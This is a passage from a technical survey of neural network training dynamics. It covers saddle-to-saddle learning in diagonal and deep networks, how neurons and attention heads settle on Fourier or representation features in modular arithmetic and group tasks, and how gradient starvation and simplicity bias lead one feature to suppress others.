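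The condition on the starting weights rules out the equal pairs used in the two-feature model, whose coefficients could never become negative. Pesme and Flammarion's two-layer theorem doesn't require solvability. It also covers data that no coefficients fit exactly, in which case the path ends at the best available fit.

All of these theorems use the squared loss. Pesme and Flammarion expect their path to hold for other convex losses with a unique minimum, but they don't prove it. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about accuracy in classification, for the logistic loss with Gaussian inputs, more examples than features and randomly sampled yes-or-no labels. It compares a two-layer diagonal network with algorithms that treat all directions in the input space alike, such as gradient descent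 with one weight per feature. With n examples and r relevant features out of d, the excess error is at most on the order of (r log d)/n for the diagonal network and at least on the order of (d − 1)/n for the other algorithms. With 10,000 examples and 5 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are about 0.0035 and 0.1, up to constant factors. The result supports the idea that training also favors solutions with few features under the logistic loss, but it doesn't establish that training moves from saddle to saddle.

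### Alternating Gradient Flows

In a general two-layer network, a neuron can turn toward any direction in the input space, so the speed of a dormant neuron changes as it turns. Kunin and colleagues handle this with a procedure called Alternating Gradient Flows, for networks whose activation function is zero at zero. It assigns each dormant neuron a *utility*, the average product of the neuron's output f_i and the residual r that the active neurons leave:

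U_i(θ) = E[f_i(x; θ) · r(x)]

Dormant neurons hardly affect the residual, so each one follows the gradient of its own utility. The direction of its weights turns toward higher utility, while their overall size ‖θ‖ grows at the rate

d‖θ‖/dt = κ · ‖θ‖^(κ−1) · U_i(θ/‖θ‖)

where κ is the growth order. A neuron becomes active when its size reaches 1. This happens when its accumulated utility, the integral of κ · U_i over time along its changing direction, reaches a threshold:

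c = ln(1/‖θ(0)‖) if κ = 2

c = (‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2

For a starting size of 0.01, the threshold is 4.6 at order 2, 99 at order 3 and about 5,000 at order 4. The *jump time* is when the first dormant neuron reaches its threshold.

The procedure alternates between two steps. In *utility maximization*, the active neurons stay fixed while each dormant neuron changes direction and accumulates utility, until one reaches its threshold. In *cost minimization*, that neuron joins the active set, and the active neurons reduce the loss until they settle at a minimum. Any active neuron that returns close to zero during this step becomes dormant again. The new residual changes the utility of every remaining dormant neuron.

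At order 2, neurons turn much faster than they grow when the initialization is tiny, so each dormant neuron grows at its maximum utility for almost the whole plateau. At higher orders, turning and growing take comparable time, so a neuron that starts in a poor direction is delayed. Kunin and colleagues therefore derive lower bounds on the jump times, rather than exact values, for the order-3 networks they study.

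They prove convergence for two-layer diagonal networks, where a feature's maximum utility is half the absolute value of its covariance with the residual. As the initialization shrinks to zero, the procedure produces the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm, so it matches gradient flow.

For fully connected two-layer linear networks, the corresponding statement is a conjecture that the network learns one rank at a time. After k drops in the loss, it would compute the best linear prediction that passes through only k directions, and the loss on each plateau would be half the total strength of the directions still missing. With strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25, the loss would fall from 2.625 to 0.625, 0.125 and finally zero. Simulations with Gaussian inputs followed the predicted sequence closely. Kunin and colleagues also apply the procedure to linear attention and to modular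 addition, where it predicts the order in which Fourier features appear. No one has yet proved that the procedure matches gradient flow in two-layer networks generally, and it doesn't cover deeper ones.

### Fully connected and homogeneous networks

For deeper networks, the strongest results describe the start of the path. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) analyses fully connected linear networks of fixed width as the starting weights shrink to zero. Gradient flow leaves the origin along a route on which the network behaves as if each layer had one neuron. It then reaches a saddle where the network's overall matrix has rank 1, so the output depends on only one direction of the input. Jacot, Ged and colleagues proposed that the later plateaus follow the same pattern.

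*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) goes further for homogeneous networks, such as deep ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Kumar and Haupt had already proved that the weights, while still tiny, either converge in direction toward a stationary point of the correlation between the network's output and the targets or shrink to almost nothing. The new paper shows that after leaving the origin, gradient flow approaches a first saddle that depends on this direction. If the direction gives some neurons zero weight, those neurons are still dormant at that saddle. The proof of this last result covers linear activations and activations raised to the second or a higher power, but not ordinary ReLU.

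Their new theorem covers gradient flow near a saddle of this kind, where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If the flow starts close enough to the saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the weights of those neurons remain small and again converge in direction, now according to their correlation with the residual. The main difficulty is that the network is no longer homogeneous in these weights alone. Kumar and Haupt solve this by splitting the output near the saddle into a part that doesn't involve these weights and a leading part that is homogeneous in them.

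In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, gradient descent left one saddle and came close to another with the same sparse structure, but they could not prove that it must. Their Neuron Pursuit algorithm, based on this pattern, trains a network with one neuron per layer, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. The algorithm shows that a network can learn by growing this way, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary training does in a deep network.

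### Why the path is not greedy

The network does not always add the feature with the largest covariance with the current residual. At a saddle, doing so would mean following the direction in which the loss curves downward most steeply. Pesme and Flammarion point out that in a diagonal network this rule would amount to orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method for sparse regression that does not always find the minimum-l1 fit.

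If feature 2 has the value 1.1 instead of 1 in the second sample of the worked example, the greedy rule and gradient flow select different features. Feature 3 still activates first, after which feature 1 has a speed of 0.25 and feature 2 a speed of −0.275. The greedy rule would then add feature 2 and finish with coefficients of −0.45 for feature 2 and 1.25 for feature 3, an l1 norm of 1.70. Gradient flow adds feature 1 because its running total is already close to the threshold, while feature 2's total would first have to reverse its earlier movement. It finishes at (0.5, 0, 0.625) as before, with an l1 norm of 1.125.

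Gradient flow can also drop a feature it has already learned, which matching pursuit never does. In a two-feature example from Pesme and Flammarion, the coefficients move from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). When feature 2 activates, the best fit requires a negative coefficient for feature 1, but sign-locking lets that coefficient fall only to zero. Feature 1 stays at zero at the saddle (0, 1.6) while its running total moves from 1 to −1, and then it returns with a negative coefficient.

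The Lasso, which adds an l1 penalty of weight λ to the squared loss, is a closer comparison. Its solutions for λ = 1/t satisfy almost the same conditions as the network's coefficients at rescaled time t. However, the Lasso conditions involve only the current residual, whereas the network's running totals add up the residuals from all of training. As a result, Lasso coefficients change continuously with λ while the network's coefficients jump, and the current coefficients alone aren't enough to predict which feature the network will learn next.

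## Proofs that a neuron or attention head settles on one feature

In a diagonal linear network, every feature has its own weights from the start, so the theorems only need to establish when each feature grows. A neuron in an ordinary network starts with a random mixture of features in the same weights, so a proof that it specializes must show why one feature outgrows the rest. The most complete proofs of this kind are for arithmetic tasks, where mathematicians can write down the possible features exactly.

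### How waves add numbers

In modular addition with *p* = 23, the sum of 15 and 12 is 4. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron has one incoming weight θ[x] for each number x and one outgoing weight ξ[j] for each answer j. Given x and y, the neuron adds θ[x] and θ[y] and applies its nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by ξ[j] and adds the product to the score of answer j.

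Any list of 23 weights equals a constant plus 11 cosine waves, where wave number k completes k full cycles over the list. Each wave has a magnitude (its height) and a phase (its sideways shift). These waves are the Fourier features. Training on all 529 pairs of numbers, with ReLU neurons and the common optimizer AdamW, left a single wave in each neuron:

θ[j] = α · cos(ωj + φ)

ξ[j] = β · cos(ωj + ψ), with ω = 2πk/p

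The outgoing phase ψ was also twice the incoming phase φ. To see why this helps, suppose the neuron squares its input. The square of cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the outgoing wave cos(ωj + 2φ) produces a term proportional to cos(ω(x + y − j)), where the phases cancel only because ψ = 2φ. This term is largest when j is the correct answer.

The multiplication also produces unwanted terms that depend on φ, but these average out over neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues prove a simple formula for the scores when the neurons also cover all frequencies equally. For *p* = 23 and two different numbers x and y, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for each of the wrong answers 2x and 2y, and −1 for everything else.

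The proofs use squaring neurons, whereas the main experiments used ReLU, but one test suggests that the learned waves don't depend much on this difference. After training with ReLU, He and colleagues replaced it with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell to about 4%, or chance level, when they used the identity or the cube, which have no even part.

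### Alignment and growth

The *misalignment* of a wave is D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small and the network still gives all answers nearly the same probability, each wave in each neuron approximately follows

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(Some displays of the last equation in the paper have a minus sign inside the bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

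In the first two equations, the magnitudes grow fastest when D is zero. In the third, D moves toward zero, and it moves faster when the magnitudes are larger. Alignment and growth therefore reinforce each other. The growth order is 3 because the square contributes two factors of the incoming weight and the outgoing weight is the third factor.

Two quantities stay constant under these equations: α² − 2β² and α²β · sin D. If both magnitudes start at κ and β has grown to R times its starting value, it follows that

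sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1))

A wave that starts 60° out of alignment is therefore within 4° of alignment by the time β has doubled. Alignment is nearly complete before the weights have grown much, so an analysis of the early stage can describe it.

A misalignment above 90° makes cos D negative, so the magnitudes shrink at first. If D starts at 150°, α falls to 75% of its initial value and β to 88% before they recover. When both return to their initial values, D has fallen to exactly 30°, so the wave then follows the same path as one that starts at 30°, but with a delay.

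As with the three-factor products in the two-feature example, the solutions become infinite after a finite time. Solving the equations for different starting misalignments gives the following times, in units of 1/(pκ):

| Starting misalignment | Time until the solution diverges |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 |
| 30° | 0.64 |
| 60° | 0.67 |
| 90° | 0.75 |
| 120° | 0.90 |
| 150° | 1.23 |

The weights of a real network stay finite, because the approximation fails once they are large enough to change its predictions.

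### Which frequency wins

He and colleagues prove that the best-aligned frequency wins under specific conditions. The neurons square their inputs, the training set contains every pair of numbers, and training follows gradient flow from tiny weights. All frequencies in the neuron start with the same magnitude in both layers, and only their phases are random. With high probability for large *p*, the frequency with the smallest misalignment then outgrows every other by any chosen factor, within a time of order log p/(pκ). Misalignment here means the smaller of D and 2π − D, so 350° counts as 10°. (The main text of the paper prints the larger of the two, but the proof uses the smaller.)

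The proof compares two frequencies in the same neuron. They obey the same equations from the same magnitude, so the better-aligned one stays better aligned and is never the smaller of the two. If ρ is the ratio of their outgoing magnitudes, then

d/dt log ρ ≥ 2pκ · cos D(0) · (ρ − 1)

where D(0) is the winner's starting misalignment. The larger the lead, the faster it grows.

The frequencies don't interact at any point in this argument, so removing the winning frequency would not change how the others grow. He and colleagues describe the outcome as a lottery in which each frequency gets its ticket at initialization.

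Because the frequencies do not suppress each other, a close contest is settled only after a lot of growth. Among 11 random misalignments between 0° and 180°, the smallest is 15° on average and the second smallest 30°. In the equations above, frequencies with these two misalignments grow to infinity at times 0.626 and 0.635. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown about 8.5-fold. The first becomes ten times as large as the second only after growing about 500-fold. In a network that starts at a magnitude of 0.02, as in some of the paper's simulations, this would mean weights of about 10, far beyond the point where the approximation holds.

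The theorem avoids this problem by letting the starting weights be as small as necessary. Networks with ordinary starting weights probably need something else, such as weight decay, to finish separating the frequencies and produce the clean single ones observed. Weight decay also removes leftover frequencies in experiments on grokking (generalization long after a network has fitted its training data).

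The proof also assumes that all starting magnitudes are equal, so it doesn't show the effect of unequal ones. The paper's evidence for that effect comes from simulations, in which frequencies with larger starting magnitudes and smaller misalignments ended up larger after 10,000 steps.

The equations allow a comparison between the advantages of larger starting magnitudes and better phase alignment. Scaling both starting magnitudes by a factor divides the divergence time by that factor. A frequency misaligned by 60° but with starting magnitudes 10% larger therefore diverges at 0.61, ahead of a perfectly aligned one at 0.62. To match the perfectly aligned frequency, one misaligned by 90° needs starting magnitudes 21% larger, and one misaligned by 150° needs them about twice as large. Magnitudes under random initialization commonly differ by more than 10%, so magnitude probably determines which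 frequency wins in many cases that a theorem about phases alone cannot describe.

For ReLU neurons, He and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a neuron already contains a single frequency k, the gradient mainly reinforces it but also pushes some weight into its multiples, such as 3k and 5k. For large *p*, the push toward the multiple rk is smaller by a factor of order r². Their simulations showed this leakage, but the original frequency remained dominant.

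Squaring neurons keep the frequencies cleaner but train less reliably. The neurons with the best-aligned phases can grow so fast that they dominate the output and leave the rest underdeveloped. Neurons thus compete with each other, in addition to the competition inside each neuron. He and colleagues suggest normalizing the gradient or the weights to reduce the competition between neurons.

### When the input favors some frequencies

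The network above receives each number in *one-hot* form, as a list with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. This list contains every frequency at equal strength, so the data give no frequency an advantage. Kunin and colleagues study a more general encoding, in which a fixed list of *p* values represents zero and shifting it by *a* places represents the number *a*. This fixed list can contain some frequencies more strongly than others.

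In the Alternating Gradient Flows procedure, dormant neurons grow according to their utility. The highest utility a neuron can reach at a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, so the experiment's strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 give maximum utilities in the ratio 64:8:1. The predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and finally to zero. Because the growth order is 3, a well-aligned neuron at the second frequency could activate before one at the first only if its weights started more than eight times as large, which helps explain why the frequencies appeared in a clear order.

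Kunin and colleagues also prove that six aligned neurons can fit one frequency completely if their magnitudes and phases are suitable. Their experiment had 18 neurons and three frequencies, an average of six neurons per frequency. The proof assumes that the whole group activates together, whereas the general procedure activates one neuron at a time.

The utility appears to have local maxima at weaker frequencies as well as at the strongest one. This contradicts Kunin and colleagues, who state that the only local maxima are at the strongest frequency, so that almost every dormant neuron would turn toward it. If a neuron is fully tuned to a weaker frequency and a small fraction ε of its amplitude moves to the strongest one, the utility from the weaker frequency falls by an amount of order ε². The utility from the strongest frequency rises only by order ε³, because a frequency contributes only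 if all three of the neuron's weight vectors contain it. Total utility therefore falls when ε is small, and the neuron stays at the weaker frequency. The predicted order of learning can still hold, since neurons at weaker frequencies grow more slowly.

With one-hot inputs, all strengths are equal and the theory predicts no order among the frequencies. Differences between the starting weights then determine the outcome, as in the lottery described above.

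### From addition to any finite group

A *group* is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, a neutral element, and a way to undo each element. For example, the six ways to reorder three objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. The order in which elements are combined usually matters for reorderings, but not for modular addition, which is also a group.

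*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to every finite group. The network is trained to predict the combination of two elements, using the complete table of combinations. *Irreducible representations* take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller independent blocks. For modular addition, these matrices are single complex numbers that trace out the waves. The group of reorderings of three objects has two 1 × 1 irreducible representations and one 2 × 2 irreducible representation.

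Each neuron squares its input and has separate weight vectors for the left element, the right element and the answer. Training changes only the direction of each vector, keeping its length at 1, and a small fixed number scales the neuron's output. He and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random start, every neuron converges to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate, and all other components vanish. The surviving coefficient matrices have rank one, and each is proportional to a product of the other two, or of their conjugate transposes. For modular addition, the phase of the answer's wave therefore equals the sum of the phases of the two input waves. If both inputs share weights, as in the earlier network, this sum is 2φ.

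The proof treats training as a climb on an energy function that measures how well the neuron's three weight vectors fit together within each representation. It rules out every resting point except those with a single representation and rank one. Training can reach some of the other points only from starting weights with exactly matching magnitudes, which has probability zero. At the rest, where several components remain or the fit is zero, some small change of direction raises the energy. These points are therefore unstable, and the paper proves that gradient flow from a random start almost never ends at one.

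The fixed length of the weight vectors adds the suppression that was missing from the earlier analysis. When order doesn't matter, all phases are aligned and all three vectors have equal magnitudes, the magnitude α_k of each frequency follows, up to constants,

dα_k/dt = α_k² − E · α_k, with E = Σ α_i³ and Σ α_i² = 1

If a neuron contains two frequencies with magnitudes 0.8 and 0.6, then E = 0.728, so the first grows at a rate of 0.058 and the second shrinks at 0.077. Without the fixed length, both would grow, at rates of 0.64 and 0.36. If both magnitudes are 0.71, neither changes, but any small difference between them grows. The second frequency's decline in the first example resembles the outcome that Zhou and colleagues proved for starting weights of ordinary size, where the total mass was also nearly fixed.

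He and colleagues also prove how starting magnitude affects which representation wins, which the earlier paper had only simulated. For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, the representation with the largest starting magnitude wins if all phases start aligned and the layers start with matching magnitudes. The ratio between the winner's magnitude and each loser's then grows at least exponentially. Separate theorems thus predict the winner when only the phases differ and when only the magnitudes differ. When both are random, the general theorem guarantees that each neuron ends with one representation but doesn't determine which.

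These results describe an approximate loss that is accurate while the network's scores are close to zero. The paper bounds the difference between training on this loss and training on the original loss over any fixed period, but the bound grows exponentially with time, and the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. A smaller output scale keeps the approximation accurate for longer, but the bound still doesn't cover that limit.

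In experiments on a group of 21 elements where the order of multiplication matters, the network reached perfect accuracy, and each of the 20 neurons shown in the paper concentrated on one representation and its conjugate. After the directions settled, He and colleagues froze them and trained only the output scales, which grew logarithmically while the loss fell toward zero. They prove that this second stage succeeds if the very wide network already ranks the correct answer first for every pair of elements and all neurons share one scale.

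### What spreads neurons over different features

If every neuron settled on the same frequency, the network would perform poorly. For modular addition, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11.

Random initialization alone can provide this variety. If the starting weights are random and have fixed length, each frequency is equally likely to win in a given neuron. He et al. prove this for the same odd-sized groups in which order doesn't matter, and also prove that the winning phases are spread evenly around the circle. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, these two properties are enough for the network to rank every correct answer first.

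In a finite network, coverage depends on the number of neurons. If each of 512 neurons independently settles on one of 11 frequencies, the chance that any frequency is missing is less than one in a billion billion. With 20 neurons, between one and two frequencies would be missing on average. The full coverage in the experiment with *p* = 23 is therefore not evidence that the neurons coordinated. In a narrow network, a useful frequency could be missing because no neuron started with enough of it.

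For groups in which order matters, the random start does favor some representations. In experiments on the 24 reorderings of four objects, He and colleagues found that more neurons settled on larger representations, which have more entries and therefore a larger total magnitude at the start. This happened even though a 3 × 3 representation can reach only about 58% of the energy of a 1 × 1 representation that is its own conjugate, so the starting weights mattered more than the reward for learning a feature. They explain the result with a scaling argument but do not prove what the final proportions are.

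Later in training, the neurons do affect one another, which can also increase the variety of frequencies they learn. According to He and colleagues, Tian (2024) showed that a modified squared loss separates into one part for each frequency. Learning frequency 3 does not reduce the part for frequency 7, so the pressure to learn frequency 7 remains. In an approximate analysis of very wide networks, each frequency's total contribution moves toward its own target value, while contributions that mix different frequencies move toward zero.

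A later framework by Tian (2025) divides training into three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. Tian's theorem on the repulsion of similar features concerns the interactive stage. Two neurons are enough to show how such repulsion can arise. Let f₁ and f₂ be the lists of their responses to all training examples, each of length 1, with cosine c between them. Suppose that the outgoing weights already fit the targets by least squares with a small penalty η, and that the targets favor no direction. The gradient then pushes f₁ in the direction

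((1 + η)² + c²) · f₁ − 2c(1 + η) · f₂

If the responses are unrelated, c is zero and the second term disappears. With c = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the direction is 1.85 · f₁ − 1.76 · f₂, which points away from the other neuron. The outgoing weights already account for much of what the two neurons share, so most of what remains to be learned is where they differ. This effect can't explain why neurons begin to specialize under small initialization, because they hardly influence one another until the network's output is no longer negligible.

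### Attention heads

The heads of an attention layer can divide up features in a similar way. Kunin and colleagues analyse a linear attention model that learns to do regression from examples in its input. Each sequence contains N pairs of an input x and a number y, followed by an input whose y the model must predict. The coefficients that relate x to y are drawn at random for each sequence. The features are the principal components of the inputs, the perpendicular directions along which they vary, ordered from largest variance to smallest.

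Each head has a value weight V, which is a single number, and two vectors, the key K and the query Q. Its growth order is 3, like that of the squaring neurons. The utility of a dormant head is

U = N · V · QᵀMK

where M is the square of the input covariance matrix, with the components that active heads have learned removed. The utility is highest when both vectors point along the remaining component with the largest variance λ, where it equals Nλ²/(3√3). All dormant heads race to learn this component. When the first one activates, it removes the component from M, and the others can gain utility only from the components that are left.

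Suppose the inputs have two components with variances 2 and 1, and each sequence has 10 examples. The maximum utility is then four times as high for the first component as for the second. The formulas of Kunin and colleagues predict that the first active head recovers 80% of the coefficient along its component on average, which lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0.70. They predict that the second head recovers 71% along the other component, which lowers the loss to 0.34. Recovery stays below 100% because a short sequence gives only a noisy estimate of the coefficients.

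Once a head has aligned with its component, its final strength can be calculated exactly. The timing is less certain, because the lower bounds on the activation times assume that keys and queries align instantly. The analysis also covers only heads with a single key and query direction, and it assumes that all other weights start at zero. The predicted sequence closely matched simulations, but no proof shows that gradient flow must follow it.

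The random start has a different role here than in modular addition, even though both models have growth order 3. A neuron tuned to a weak frequency stays there because a stronger frequency would have to gain weight in all three weight vectors. In a head, a stronger component has to gain weight only in the key and query, since the value weight V serves every component. If a head is tuned to a weaker component and a small fraction ε of its key and query moves to a stronger one, the utility lost and the utility gained are both of order ε², and the gain is larger. The weaker component is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and a dormant head keeps turning toward the strongest component left to learn. In the linear attention model, the data largely determine which component is learned next, and the starting weights determine which head learns it. The exception is a head that starts so large and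 so close to a weaker component that it activates before it can turn.

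## When one learned feature slows the others in classification

The theorems for diagonal linear networks use the squared loss, under which a learned feature suppresses another only if the two are correlated. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy instead, under which suppression works through individual examples. Once the network classifies an example confidently, that example adds almost nothing to the gradient of any feature it contains.

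### How a confident prediction removes gradient

Label two classes y = 1 and y = −1, and let the sign of the network's output f be its prediction. The *margin* of an example is m = y · f, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The cross-entropy loss for two classes, also called the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient for any weight contains the factor

1/(1 + e^m)

This factor is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, and multiplied by y it acts as the residual. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. All features in an example share this factor, so a feature that raises the margin reduces the gradient for every other feature in that example.

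Take two equally useful features, each equal to y where it is present. In 80% of the examples both are present, in 10% only the first, and in 10% only the second. The covariance of feature 2 with the residual then changes as follows:

| State of the network | Covariance left for feature 2 |
|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.45 |
| Feature 1 learned, with coefficient 5 | 0.055 |
| The same, with the examples that lack feature 1 memorized | 0.006 |

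In the second row, 90% of the remaining covariance comes from the 10% of examples that contain only feature 2. Those examples keep feature 2 growing at about an eighth of its original speed. If the network fits them in some other way, such as by memorizing their noise, very little gradient is left.

With cross-entropy, the second feature keeps growing, though very slowly, because the loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum. In the example of the redundant floor-area columns, let x₁ = y and x₂ = y/2, with both coefficients starting at one millionth. The relation b₂ = √(b(0) · b₁) holds for this loss too, but b₁ no longer stops near 1. It reaches 5 at about t = 34, 10 at about t = 1,260 and 20 at about t = 13 million, when b₂ is still only 0.0045. In theory b₂ grows forever, but no practical training run would last long enough for the model to use the second feature.

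### The gradient starvation theorem

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect. In its simplified model, every example of a class contains one feature and only a fraction contain a second. The second feature identifies the class perfectly, yet the trained network does not confidently classify an example that contains only that feature. The paper also describes an experiment in which a network was trained on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. The network learned to classify by brightness alone.

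In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this idea for the lazy regime, where the output is approximately a linear function of the weights. They multiply the gradient of the output at each training example by the example's label and collect the results in one matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns. Each pattern consists of a direction in weight space (which they call a feature), a strength s, and a list of how much of the feature each example contains. The network's *response* z to a feature is the sum of the examples' margins, weighted by that list.

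Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

The star marks the value at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this inequality for two features when s₁ is larger than s₂, each feature belongs mainly to its own example, and the examples overlap slightly. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared weights.

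The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be small. Suppose the overlap is 0.1 and s₂² is 10 times the penalty weight. Raising s₁² from 20 to 100 times the penalty weight then lowers the calculated response to feature 2 at the end of training only from 1.46 to 1.41.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations, as the theorem's name implies. The theorem's inequality compares the end points of two training runs on different data, whereas starvation happens during a single run. The differential equation in the proof doesn't show starvation either, because it tracks the examples' gradient factors in a reformulated problem, not the network's weights. The penalty also gives the linearized problem a single solution,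 so the random start cannot affect which feature does better. The theorem therefore establishes suppression but not amplification.

Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments with ordinary networks come closer to winner-take-all selection. In one, a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two curved groups of points in the plane. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow horizontal gap between them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers did not change this, but the penalty they propose on the network's outputs did.

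The test on colored handwritten digits is harder to interpret. The color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples, where the network's accuracy fell to 23.7%. A network trained on gray images reached 73.0%. However, a random quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Color was the better predictor during training, so even an ideal learner would have used it. The result shows that the network relied on color, but not that color kept it from learning shape.

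### When the simplest feature wins completely

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A linear coordinate, with one class below zero and the other above, needs one piece. A 5-slab coordinate, where the classes alternate over five intervals, needs four.

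One experiment tested which features a trained network uses by replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from a randomly drawn example, which breaks the feature's link with the label. It then measured how well the outputs still ranked the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With one linear coordinate and up to 249 slab coordinates, randomizing every slab coordinate left the score at 1.0, but randomizing the linear coordinate alone lowered it to 0.5. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on data without the linear coordinate.

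The same happened with images made by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs.

In another experiment, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each 7-slab coordinate still predicted all of them. After a search over learning rates and other settings, the networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had fitted many of the noisy examples without learning a 7-slab coordinate that would have predicted those labels.

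Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a fixed value, usually 1. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons with fixed outgoing weights. One input coordinate is linear, another is a 3-slab, and the remaining d − 2 are noise. After a bounded number of steps, the incoming weights on the linear coordinate are at least order √d times larger than those on the slab. The slab weights have barely moved, and the margin is just below 1.

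The proof depends on a difference between the gradients for the linear and 3-slab features. The label times the linear coordinate is 1 in every example, so every example moves that coordinate's weight in the same direction. For the 3-slab coordinate, one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 or 1, so the products are 0, 1 and −1, which cancel on average. The network fits the data with the linear feature before it can learn to detect the slabs, and the hinge loss then has little gradient left.

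Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that one feature can keep excluding the others even with cross-entropy loss and unlimited training time. In their data, the coordinates are independent given the label, and only one is linearly separable. They study gradient flow in an infinitely wide ReLU network in the feature-learning regime. If the flow converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's final direction depends only on the linear coordinate. This follows from Chizat and Bach's earlier result that such training ends at the classifier with the largest possible margin for its total weight.

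Under these conditions, the winning feature is simpler than the others and also separates the classes more widely. The linear coordinate must separate them by a distance of at least 2, while the other coordinates can separate them by at most 1. The theorem of Shah and colleagues does not require this wider separation.

On real photographs, Morwani and colleagues found strong but incomplete exclusion. They trained a layer of 100 ReLU neurons on 2,048 features from an existing image network, then identified the few input directions that carried most of the learned weights. For each test image, they kept those directions and replaced everything else with values from another image, or did the reverse:

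| Task | Directions kept | Normal accuracy | Other directions replaced | Main directions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 of 2,048 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

A second network trained without the main directions was still accurate, so the neglected directions contained useful information. However, they were partly used, since replacing them changed the size of the outputs by 25% to 34%.

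Şirin and colleagues provide more recent evidence that networks can favor a simple feature over one that predicts the class better. They studied images, such as tissue samples and types of ground, where fine texture identifies the class. Networks relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, which describe broad changes in brightness. Removing these components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. For ground types, a ResNet-50 improved from 69.0% to 76.8% on average over six training settings. This fits the idea that broad shading suppressed the learning of texture, although removing the shading may also have helped by making the images less variable.

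### When the random start decides between equal features

Shah and colleagues found that averaging several independently trained networks did not recover the complex features, because every network relied on the same simple one. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study the opposite case, where several features are equally simple. A photograph of a car may show its wheels, headlights and windows, and any of these is enough to recognize the car. They call such data *multi-view*, and the 80/10/10 split in the first illustration comes from their thought experiment.

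The theorem assumes k classes with two features each. Most examples contain both features of their class at full strength, while a small fraction μ contain only one at full strength. The network has a single trained layer, and its activation function behaves like a fourth power for small inputs and like ReLU for large ones, so the growth order is 4. The proof also works for other powers of at least 3, the same threshold at which early leads began to widen in the two-feature example.

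Training with cross-entropy then has two stages. In each class, the network first learns the feature with the better start and uses it to classify nearly all the examples that contain it. This leaves the single-view examples with the other feature. The main version of the theorem uses about k^0.2 single-view examples per class, or four if k is 1,000, and only about half of these lack the learned feature. These two examples provide too little gradient for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorizes their noise instead.

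For large k, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network almost certainly reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. For almost every class, it has learned one feature and not the other. The random starting weights determine which one it learns, even if one of the two tends to appear more strongly in the data. Averaging the outputs of a modest number of independently trained networks (an ensemble) lowers the error to at most 0.001μ, because each feature is learned by some of them.

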